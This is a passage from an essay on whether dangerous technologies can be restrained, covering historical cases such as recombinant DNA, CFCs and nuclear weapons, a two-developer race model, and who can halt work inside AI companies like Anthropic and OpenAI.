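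One of Hughes's studies followed the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia under very high pressure. After the war it had expensive equipment and skilled engineers who needed something to do, so it used similar methods to make petrol from coal. Oil then became cheap, and the project looked like a costly mistake. By 1933 the company, now part of IG Farben, wanted a guaranteed buyer, and Hitler's new government wanted fuel that didn't depend on imports, so they made a deal. The company's earlier investments had made the deal much more attractive, though they didn't force the company to accept it.

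In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for governments now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government that wanted to ban a dangerous kind of AI in 2015 would have struggled to say what the law should forbid. A government that waits until banks and hospitals rely on that AI will know what to forbid, but many more people will object.

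Leaded petrol is a good example of late control, but it fits the early half of the dilemma less well. Oil companies began selling it in the United States in 1923, and scientists warned about lead poisoning within two years, though the government lacked proof that traffic fumes would harm the public. Refineries and car engines then came to depend on lead for decades. Its use fell in the 1970s partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to meet the Clean Air Act.

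Collingridge advised favouring technologies that are easy to correct and not depending on any one of them too soon. This contradicts the advice of supporters of "permissionless innovation". Dotson quotes one of them, Adam Thierer, who wants to allow new technologies by default because problems, "if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Addressing problems later works well for a bad phone app, but it may be too late for a technology that becomes entrenched quickly or could do irreversible damage.

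### Competition as a selecting force

The political scientist Allan Dafoe tried to reconcile the two sides in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He argued that historians who study one machine or town tend to find choices, while those who study whole civilisations over centuries tend to find regular patterns, and that both can be right. He called his explanation for the patterns military–economic adaptationism.

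Technology spreads through a process like natural selection. States and companies try different technologies and ways of organising themselves, some of which bring more wealth or military strength. Groups that adopt these conquer the others, outgrow them or persuade them to copy. Groups that abstain, even for excellent reasons, lose territory, customers or influence over time. A single country can still make a real choice, and that choice may last for generations, but only a narrow range of arrangements survives across the whole system.

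Japan fits this theory well. In the late 16th century, Japanese armies used guns in very large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns then unified the country, limited its foreign contacts and restricted gunmaking, and for more than two hundred years they had little reason to improve their weapons. In 1853 four American warships, two of them steam-powered, arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan began to import and build modern weapons, the shogunate fell in 1868, and in 1905 the Japanese navy destroyed a Russian fleet. The shoguns could neglect military technology only while no strong rival threatened them.

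London's electricity supply is evidence against the view that technology develops beyond anyone's control. Britain was competing with Germany in trade and naval power, and cheap electricity helped industry. Yet an 1882 law discouraged investors by allowing local authorities to buy out private electricity companies after 21 years, and many councils wanted to keep control of their own supply. According to the historian Thomas Hughes, Greater London still had 65 electricity utilities and ten frequencies just before the First World War, while Berlin and Chicago each relied mainly on one large company. *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview with Hughes, adds that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. He took such cases as evidence that people can control technology.

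A defender of Dafoe's theory could point out that Parliament did pass a law to create a national grid in 1926, after the war had shown how badly Britain needed more power. But if competition can take forty years to work, the theory is little help to anyone planning for the next five. Without a time limit, no evidence could disprove it either. Barnett and colleagues face this problem with human cloning, which they admit looks like a real counterexample. They answer that cloning has been feasible for only about a generation and would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They may be right, but the same answer could be given for any technology that people have so far declined to use.

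The theory is still useful for predicting when restraint will be hardest. That should be when a technology quickly gives a large advantage and nobody has authority over all the competitors. A ban would have to change at least one of those conditions.

### A race between two developers

A small example shows how competition can limit choice. Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to continue a dangerous project or pause it, without knowing what the other will do. A developer gets 10 if it continues alone, 5 if both continue, 0 if it pauses alone, and 4 if both pause. If either continues, both also bear an expected loss D, the chance of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do them.

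| | B continues | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A continues** | A gets 5 − D; B gets 5 − D | A gets 10 − D; B gets −D |
| **A pauses** | A gets −D; B gets 10 − D | A gets 4; B gets 4 |

If B continues, A gets 5 − D by continuing and −D by pausing. Continuing is better by 5 however terrible the disaster would be, because pausing would lose A the race without removing the danger. If B pauses, A gets 10 − D by continuing and 4 by pausing, so A will keep to a joint pause only if D exceeds 6.

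When D is below 1, both developers would rather race. When D is between 1 and 6, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do better by pausing together but each would gain by cheating. For instance, if D is 3, an even race gives each developer 2 and a joint pause gives each 4, but a developer who breaks the pause gets 7.

When D is above 6, a developer no longer gains by racing while the other pauses, but it will still race if it expects the other to. A should pause if it thinks the chance that B will pause is greater than 5 ÷ (D − 1), which is about 71 percent when D is 8 and 50 percent when D is 11. So even two developers who believe the danger is serious may need some way to check on each other before they trust each other enough to pause.

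The result changes if each extra developer who continues adds to the danger. Suppose the expected loss is d when one developer continues and 2d when both do. If its rival continues, A now gets 5 − 2d by continuing and −d by pausing, so pausing is better once d exceeds 5. If d is between 5 and 6, each developer wants to continue only if the other pauses. Above 6, each should pause whatever the other does. A developer who believes its own work adds this much danger would stop even if its rivals didn't, but one who thinks its rivals will cause the disaster anyway will see its own contribution as small and carry on.

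An authority over both developers could change the numbers more directly by penalizing any developer that continued. With the original rules and D at 3, a guaranteed penalty of more than 5 would make pausing the best choice in every case. If the authority caught only half of the developers that continued, the penalty would have to be more than 10.

The example is much simpler than real life, where developers choose repeatedly, can watch each other and often disagree about the danger. It also counts only the losses the developers expect to bear themselves. If a disaster would mostly harm other people, D could be low for the developers and very high for everyone else, and the developers would race even though the public would want them to stop.

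### Who gains when people think it is inevitable

Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs and help "accelerate the inevitable". The Cosmos Institute calls this kind of reasoning "technocalvinism" and objects that it lets people speed up a harmful technology without accepting blame.

Dotson's broader criticism is that determinism works as a "governing mentality", a set of assumptions that makes some choices seem impossible before anyone debates them. This resembles Lukes's third dimension of power. If citizens believe a technology will arrive regardless, they ask how to adapt to it, and the companies that build it avoid awkward questions. Dotson's example is the word "agribusiness", which made large industrial farms look like the next stage of progress in the mid-20th-century United States. Officials then supported policies that helped such farms replace smaller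 ones, and the prediction came true partly because people had believed it.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the Irish academic James O'Sullivan (2025) applies the charge to AI. He describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which companies predict superintelligence, investors fund it because it seems close, and researchers go where the funding is. Governments then hesitate to regulate for fear of weakening their own countries' companies. When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, "what they mean is, you can't stop us". He also notes that since the mid-20th century, people have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

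O'Sullivan is right that these beliefs help AI companies raise money and resist regulation. But the beliefs could still be true, and failed forecasts from the 1960s are weak evidence about today's systems. He also treats warnings of catastrophe and claims of inevitability as parts of the same sales pitch, but many of the people who give the warnings want governments to stop the work.

There is also good evidence of this competitive pressure. Google announced a conversational AI system called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from general release, partly because it worried about false answers. Google could hold back while no competitor offered anything similar, but within about ten weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT in November 2022, it announced a public rival, Bard. When an advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in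 market value in a day.

O'Sullivan's own account of OpenAI supports the same conclusion. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed, and he was soon back in charge. O'Sullivan sees this as proof that profit mattered more than the company's stated mission. The episode also suggests that a board that tries to restrain its company may drive the staff to another one.

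The race results partly from companies' own choices, since Microsoft and OpenAI helped create the pressure that Google felt. A company can therefore exaggerate its helplessness and still be partly right about it. One way to test its claim is to see how it responds to a rule that would also bind its rivals. In the two-developer example, if D is between 1 and 6, both developers would be better off under an enforceable joint pause, so a developer who sincerely wants to stop but can't do so alone should support one. The executives who said in September 2026 that only government could slow them down were claiming to be in that position. How their companies respond to a specific bill will be better evidence than the claim.

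## Technologies that were restrained, and who restrained them

Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar whose book Chesterman reviewed, thinks there are many cases of people who had the means and a strong reason to build a powerful technology but didn't. Such cases would be evidence that powerful technologies don't always arrive once they become possible. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes more than a dozen, and his full list has about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more analysis.

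Maas counts both long delays and deliberate decisions to stop as restraint, whatever the reason. English businesses neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. A Soviet committee ended work on OGAS, an early plan for a computer network similar to the internet. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon.

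The research group AI Impacts uses a narrower definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* counts a case only if somebody might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would not directly affect them. A company that drops a product because it loses money would not count. The group has investigated nuclear power, geoengineering, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the genetic engineering of humans.

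Sceptics reply that most abandoned technologies were never much good. Some of Maas's examples are open to this objection. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries are a more obvious explanation. Maas answers that people tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology was never viable, even when a treaty or public pressure stopped it. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says its biggest doubt is whether anyone in its cases could have captured the gains. Settling the matter requires asking, in each case, who wanted the technology and what they gave up.

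### Scientists and the people who fund them

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put genes from a tumour virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague, Robert Pollack, heard about this in 1971 and called Berg to object. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe.

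Three years later, Berg asked other scientists to wait too. The open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) urged scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and they had no legal authority over anyone. But they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done much to develop the technique, so some of the people best able to do the experiments had promised not to.

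The voluntary moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and most agreed to resume work under strict rules. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* reports no known violations of the moratorium, although nobody was inspecting laboratories.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds most medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines in 1976. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on exit. Members of Congress introduced at least sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none passed. The NIH could still enforce its guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines but did so voluntarily,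 according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025). In Europe, an association of molecular biologists called EMBO took on much of the advisory work. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) credits it with a key part in guidelines on both continents.

Cook-Deegan describes two known breaches of the guidelines. In early 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a DNA carrier that the NIH's committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a certified carrier, and announced their success without mentioning what had happened. A journalist uncovered the breach months later, and investigators took no further action. The NIH was much harder on Martin Cline, a Los Angeles physician who put recombinant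 DNA into two patients in 1980, one in Israel and one in Italy. Cline gave up the chair of his department and lost several grants. American rules covered his work abroad because they applied to his university and his funding.

The technology clearly had commercial appeal. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer went on to co-found the biotechnology company Genentech. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, sees the San Francisco breach as a sign that nobody was effectively regulating the commercial race that followed. But scientists gave up little during the moratorium, since it covered only some experiments and their rivals were waiting too. The dangers then turned out to be much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH relaxed its rules. So although the case is good evidence that researchers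 will accept a pause, it gives little reason to think they would accept a permanent ban on something so profitable.

Scientists later tried to restrain heritable gene editing, which alters an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants would inherit. *Trust in Science* compares this campaign with the earlier one. In both, private discussions led to a published call for a ban on certain uses and then to a large conference. Many governments also had laws on the subject, and Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries prohibit the practice.

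He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, China, edited human embryos anyway. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports the prosecution's case that his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, hoping to produce babies immune to it. Two women gave birth to three babies. A district court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It convicted him of practising medicine illegally, because Chinese criminal law had no offence that covered edited embryos until 2021.

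The prison sentence may have deterred others, but the authorities began to investigate only after He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born. By Rosenbacke and colleagues' standard, China punished He but did not control him, because nobody stopped him in time. Violations like his are hard to detect because an embryo laboratory is small and looks much the same whether or not anyone there is breaking the law.

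The objection about unattractive technologies has some force here. Hunt explains that the usual editing tool, CRISPR-Cas9, can cause large unintended changes in an embryo, and perhaps the loss of a whole chromosome. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can already avoid passing it on by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Few reputable doctors therefore had much reason to break the ban.

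That may be changing. Hunt describes two new studies that edited embryos far more precisely, although scientists warn of significant obstacles to doing it safely. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes three startups that were considering edited pregnancies. One closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie then started another, Origin Genomics. Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) reports that the new company wants to prove that the benefits of repairing disease genes outweigh the risks. In the United States, the main barrier is a clause in yearly spending laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of edited embryos, so Congress could lift the ban by omitting that clause. Germany made the practice a crime, which is harder to undo. But Cook-Deegan warned in the 1990s that the German wording could also block a treatment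 for inherited disease that lawmakers hadn't foreseen.

Opponents of geoengineering restrained it without any specific law. The most discussed method is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that scientists long treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on it. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Outdoor experiments remained rare because most climate scientists opposed them and funding agencies took their advice. When someone proposed one, environmental groups lobbied committees and governments to refuse it, working with Indigenous groups where they could.

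In 2021, a Harvard team studying solar geoengineering wanted to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected along with environmental groups. The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight, and Harvard eventually abandoned the project. In 2022, a startup called Make Sunsets released small amounts of sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico, and Mexico's government responded by announcing a ban. The restraint looks weaker now, because a British government agency said in 2025 that it would fund several small outdoor experiments.

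AI Impacts estimates that spraying would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a single large country would gain only about $10 billion a year by the same estimate, a coastal city could build sea walls more cheaply, and an oil company might gain almost nothing. AI Impacts also assumes that the side effects would be much less harmful than global warming, which many climate scientists would dispute. Governments say they cannot deploy the technology until research shows it is safe, and opposition to experiments keeps anyone from finding out whether it is. A small number of people can therefore hold back a technology at this early stage, as long as nobody powerful badly wants it.

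### Treaties on weapons

Powerful governments, by contrast, wanted the atomic bomb very much. In June 1946, when only the United States had it, President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

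The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before inspections, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was useless without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Each government had asked the other to take the first risk. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay, mentions similar self-interest in early proposals for an international security force, which often meant the proposer's own armed services under an international flag. Even a better plan might have failed in 1946, because Stalin was already building a bomb and no one had authority over both countries.

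The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required less. It let five countries (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other members promised never to acquire any. In return they could have civilian nuclear technology, subject to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency cannot punish anyone, but it can report a country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Countries that make nuclear equipment also restrict its export, and a few governments have attacked other countries' nuclear sites.

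Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy worried in 1963 might have them in the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason more countries don't have the bomb. Many felt safe under American or Soviet protection, and some yielded to pressure from an ally. South Korea, for example, gave up a secret weapons program in the 1970s after the United States threatened to withdraw military support.

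Maas notes that governments undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Some were little more than studies, so the count overstates their restraint. South Africa is a stronger example because it built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. By then its government faced less of a threat and was about to share power with people it had never intended to have nuclear weapons.

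AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues from the history of nuclear weapons that preventing an invention is easier than preventing other countries from copying it, because the copiers know that it works and can often obtain designs or expertise. According to AI Impacts, only the United States and France developed nuclear weapons independently. A country that wants a bomb still has to produce enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually requires large and unusual facilities.

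Biological weapons are much easier to hide, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also grow germs for an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Imperiale and Casadevall write that the treaty has 188 member states but no provisions for verification, partly because weapons programs are difficult to identify.

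The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and broke it from the start. In the 1970s it expanded its program behind an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

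The United States had ended its own offensive program in 1969, partly because officials thought that biological weapons were unreliable and that nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. To that extent the objection is right. But Soviet leaders studied the same kind of weapon and decided it was worth a huge secret effort, so it was not obviously useless. Imperiale and Casadevall stress that there was no documented biological attack by one state on another in the treaty's first 50 years. That is encouraging about use, which would be hard to conceal, but it is weak evidence about whether states developed such weapons, and an AI ban would have to prevent development.

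### The ozone treaty

The most successful ban was on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required wealthy countries to halve their consumption of CFCs. Later amendments turned this into a complete phase-out.

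Each government enforced the rules through its own laws, usually with quotas for producers and importers. The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out: from 1990 members stopped importing CFCs from them, and later banned their products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. This gave countries that wanted to export appliances a good reason to join. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and received money from a shared fund, which helped persuade China and India to sign, and every UN member eventually joined.

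The American chemical company DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, making about a quarter of the world's total. It spent years disputing the science and opposing regulation. Around 1980 it cut back its research on substitutes because it expected no further limits. In 1986 it accepted the need for an international limit, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. They made up only about 2 percent of its sales, and DuPont could hope to sell the replacements to the same customers at higher prices.

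DuPont revived its search for CFC substitutes when regulation began to look likely. This timing suggests that the treaty did more than ratify what the company wanted, contrary to what critics sometimes conclude. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and profitable, and most manufacturers would have gone on using them. World production fell from about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s to almost nothing by 2010.

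Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The scientists found the cheating by measuring the air at distant monitoring stations, without inspecting any factories.

### Germany's nuclear reactors

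Voters and regulators can also end the use of a technology that already works. Germany got more than a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power in 2010, and that autumn Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of the country's 17 reactors. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s and a Green party that had grown out of it.

The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Within days, German Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered her country's oldest reactors to shut for three months. Later that month her party lost control of Baden-Württemberg, a state it had governed for almost 58 years, to a coalition led by the Greens. In June the federal parliament voted by a large majority to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three ran until April 2023 because of a gas shortage.

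Germany's parliament had clear authority to phase out nuclear power, and enforcement was simple because nobody can run a nuclear power station secretly or without a licence. The plants' owners challenged the law in court. Germany's constitutional court upheld most of it but ruled that they deserved some compensation, and the government agreed in 2021 to pay about €2.4 billion.

The owners of the reactors wouldn't have sued if the reactors weren't worth running. AI Impacts estimates that countries which restrict nuclear power sometimes lose tens of billions of dollars a year and thousands of lives, since coal smoke kills people. But much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as cleaner air, which power companies can't charge for. Germany could also make electricity in other ways and buy some from its neighbours. France kept its reactors, but that didn't defeat the purpose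 of closing the German ones.

Stopping construction can also slow invention. AI Impacts argues that nuclear power stations were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number of new plants and engineers had fewer chances to learn. Regulators have an incentive to be cautious because people blame them for accidents they allowed but rarely for benefits they prevented. AI Impacts found the same incentive in the ethics boards that oversee vaccine trials.

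### Which of these conditions AI meets

Restraint was easiest when producers were few, outsiders could see their work, customers had a substitute, and the important parties agreed on the harm. No case required all four. Geneticists paused their work although outsiders could not see their facilities, and Germany closed its reactors although France disagreed about the danger. AI meets some of these conditions only in part.

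| Condition | Where it helped | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | CFCs; recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly. Few companies can train the most capable systems, and they depend on a few chip suppliers |
| Visible facilities | Nuclear power; enrichment of uranium | Partly. Data centers are easy to find, but their purpose is not |
| Substitutes | CFCs; German electricity | Partly. Weaker AI would serve many customers, but not a developer that wants to outdo its rivals |
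| A shared sense of harm | CFCs; gene-edited babies | No. Many experts and company leaders warn of disaster, but governments disagree about the danger |
| Little profit before the goal | Geoengineering | No. Each more capable system can earn money |
| Partial compliance still helps | CFCs; nuclear weapons | Not for superintelligence, if one system could cause a global disaster |

AI Impacts is fairly optimistic about the first two conditions. It argues that current systems need a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track, and that industries depend on a few centres of expertise that don't simply move abroad when a government regulates them. A ban wouldn't necessarily require the world police state that some critics fear. But AI already has centres of expertise in both the United States and China, so no single government could shut down the whole field. A trained system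 is also software, which thieves can copy far more easily than a reactor. AI Impacts concedes that a data centre training an AI may be difficult to distinguish from one updating a search engine. In this respect AI is closer to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, and a secret training run would not release a detectable gas like the CFC-11 that exposed a factory.

Maas identifies profit as another difference. Technologies were easier to restrain when they needed many years of uncertain work and had no profitable uses along the way, or when a single institution controlled them. Several AI companies already sell each system while they work on the next. The scientists at Asilomar acted before their industry existed, whereas AI already has what Hughes called technological momentum. A taboo like the one that held back geoengineering for decades would be almost impossible to create for AI now.

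The historical cases are also better evidence for delay than for a permanent ban. AI Impacts says most of the evidence comes from pauses of about 50 years. A bigger problem may be that an AI ban could tolerate less cheating. The ozone layer could recover despite some illegal factories, and most people consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a reasonable success even though nine states have nuclear weapons. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a ban believe, a ban would have failed completely if nine countries had it.

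## Who can say no inside an AI company

Only a few companies can train the most capable AI systems, so it matters a great deal who can stop work inside them. The candidates are the chief executive, the board of directors, whoever controls the shareholders' votes, the investors and cloud suppliers, and the staff. A chief executive can usually cancel a training run or a release with one instruction. It is less clear who could stop the company if the chief executive wanted to carry on.

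### Who controls the board

In an American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors hire and dismiss the chief executive. Whoever holds most of the votes therefore usually controls the company. At the four best-known American developers, the general public doesn't hold most of the votes, even where it can buy shares.

Anthropic published its governance arrangements before it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company's seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another special share and elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust has already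 used its power, for example to appoint Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to persuade the directors it had elected to do so, or replace them with others who would, and a training run could finish in the meantime.

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Amodei owns only about 2 percent of the company. He therefore needs his co-founders' support. Each founder has one vote on how to use their joint share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide. The founders' share was a late addition to the prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares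 seven drafts and finds that the first left control with the Trust.

The Trust's position is not entirely secure. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, by ailabwatch, examines an earlier charter that let holders of 85 percent of the votes change the Trust's powers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the 2026 prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Employees have a special class of share for such questions. If thezvi is right, the Trust can resist outside investors but not the founders and employees acting together.

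This changes if the founders leave. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The Trust will therefore be strongest after most of the people it might have needed to restrain have left. For now, The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules normally reserve that committee for independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt because it counts as a controlled company.

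OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned only about a quarter of the business but kept the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that a safety committee of the Foundation could halt the release of a model. This power is the clearest formal veto at any of the four companies. But almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the two boards were unlikely to disagree.

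Google and Meta have no equivalent of either body. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. At Meta, similar shares gave Mark Zuckerberg about 61 percent of the votes. The Legal 500 reports that a lawsuit in Delaware is challenging a change to Meta's shares that was intended to preserve his control.

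| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the Foundation's safety committee on a release |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four of seven, and the founders' share decides the others | A majority of the board |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin holding just over half the votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
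| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding about 61 percent of the votes | The board on paper, but Zuckerberg can replace it |

Zuckerberg comes closest to the popular image of one person in charge. Other shareholders can embarrass him but not outvote him, so he alone could decide to stop Meta's AI development or to ignore everyone who wanted it stopped. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* mentions that Meta resisted activist shareholders' concerns about children's safety for years before it agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve them.

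### When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board tried to overrule its chief executive in 2023. The nonprofit's board then controlled the whole company, and investors had no vote on who sat on it. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

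Nobody had overturned the board's authority. The directors gave in because OpenAI depended on people who didn't accept their decision:

- **Staff.** More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. They knew how to build the systems, and the directors did not.
- **Buyers of shares.** OpenAI had been arranging a sale that would let employees sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the sale at risk, so many employees stood to lose a lot of money.
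- **Microsoft.** It had promised OpenAI about $13 billion, provided the computers, and had a licence to use much of the technology. Once it offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues, they had somewhere to continue.

Microsoft's offer was probably the most important of these. The employees could have resigned without it, but they would have needed months to find enough money and computing power elsewhere. Because of the offer, the board risked being left with an almost empty company while its former staff did the same work for Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. By Dahl's subtraction, the directors' decision would have made little difference to whether the technology was built.

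The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop dangerous work. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive and barely explained why, so employees who might have supported a decision made for safety were not given that reason. OpenAI's summary of a later outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about safety or the pace of development. A board that ordered a three-month halt, published its evidence and kept the chief executive might do better.

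If Anthropic's Trust used its directors to remove Amodei, and the other founders and most employees objected, the Trust would face the same combination of executives and staff that defeated OpenAI's board. On thezvi's reading, that combination could also win a formal vote.

### What investors and suppliers can demand

Outside investors have little formal power at Anthropic. Public shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the vote, and large partners such as Google and Amazon hold shares that generally carry no votes. Yet Google and Amazon each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the listing price. The Tech Portal reports that Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering.

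Several of these investors also sell Anthropic its computing power. thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's "regardless of actual usage". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists up to another $120.5 billion for Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Google and SpaceXAI are among Anthropic's most important suppliers, and both also develop rival AI systems.

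These contracts create structural power, because the bills alone give Anthropic a reason not to slow down. A supplier that wanted to slow it down could refuse to renew a contract or sell it more computers. That would be a strong veto if Anthropic could not replace what that one supplier provided, but Anthropic buys from several clouds, partly to avoid depending on any one of them. Suppliers also make money when an AI company grows, so they are much more able than willing to stop one.

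Anthropic's commitments and cash give a rough idea of whether it could afford to stop. The Tech Portal puts the commitments at about $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could therefore pay a year of these bills with no sales, even before counting the roughly $79 billion it raised in November, though it would also have to cover salaries and other costs. If it paused only training, it could keep selling its existing models.

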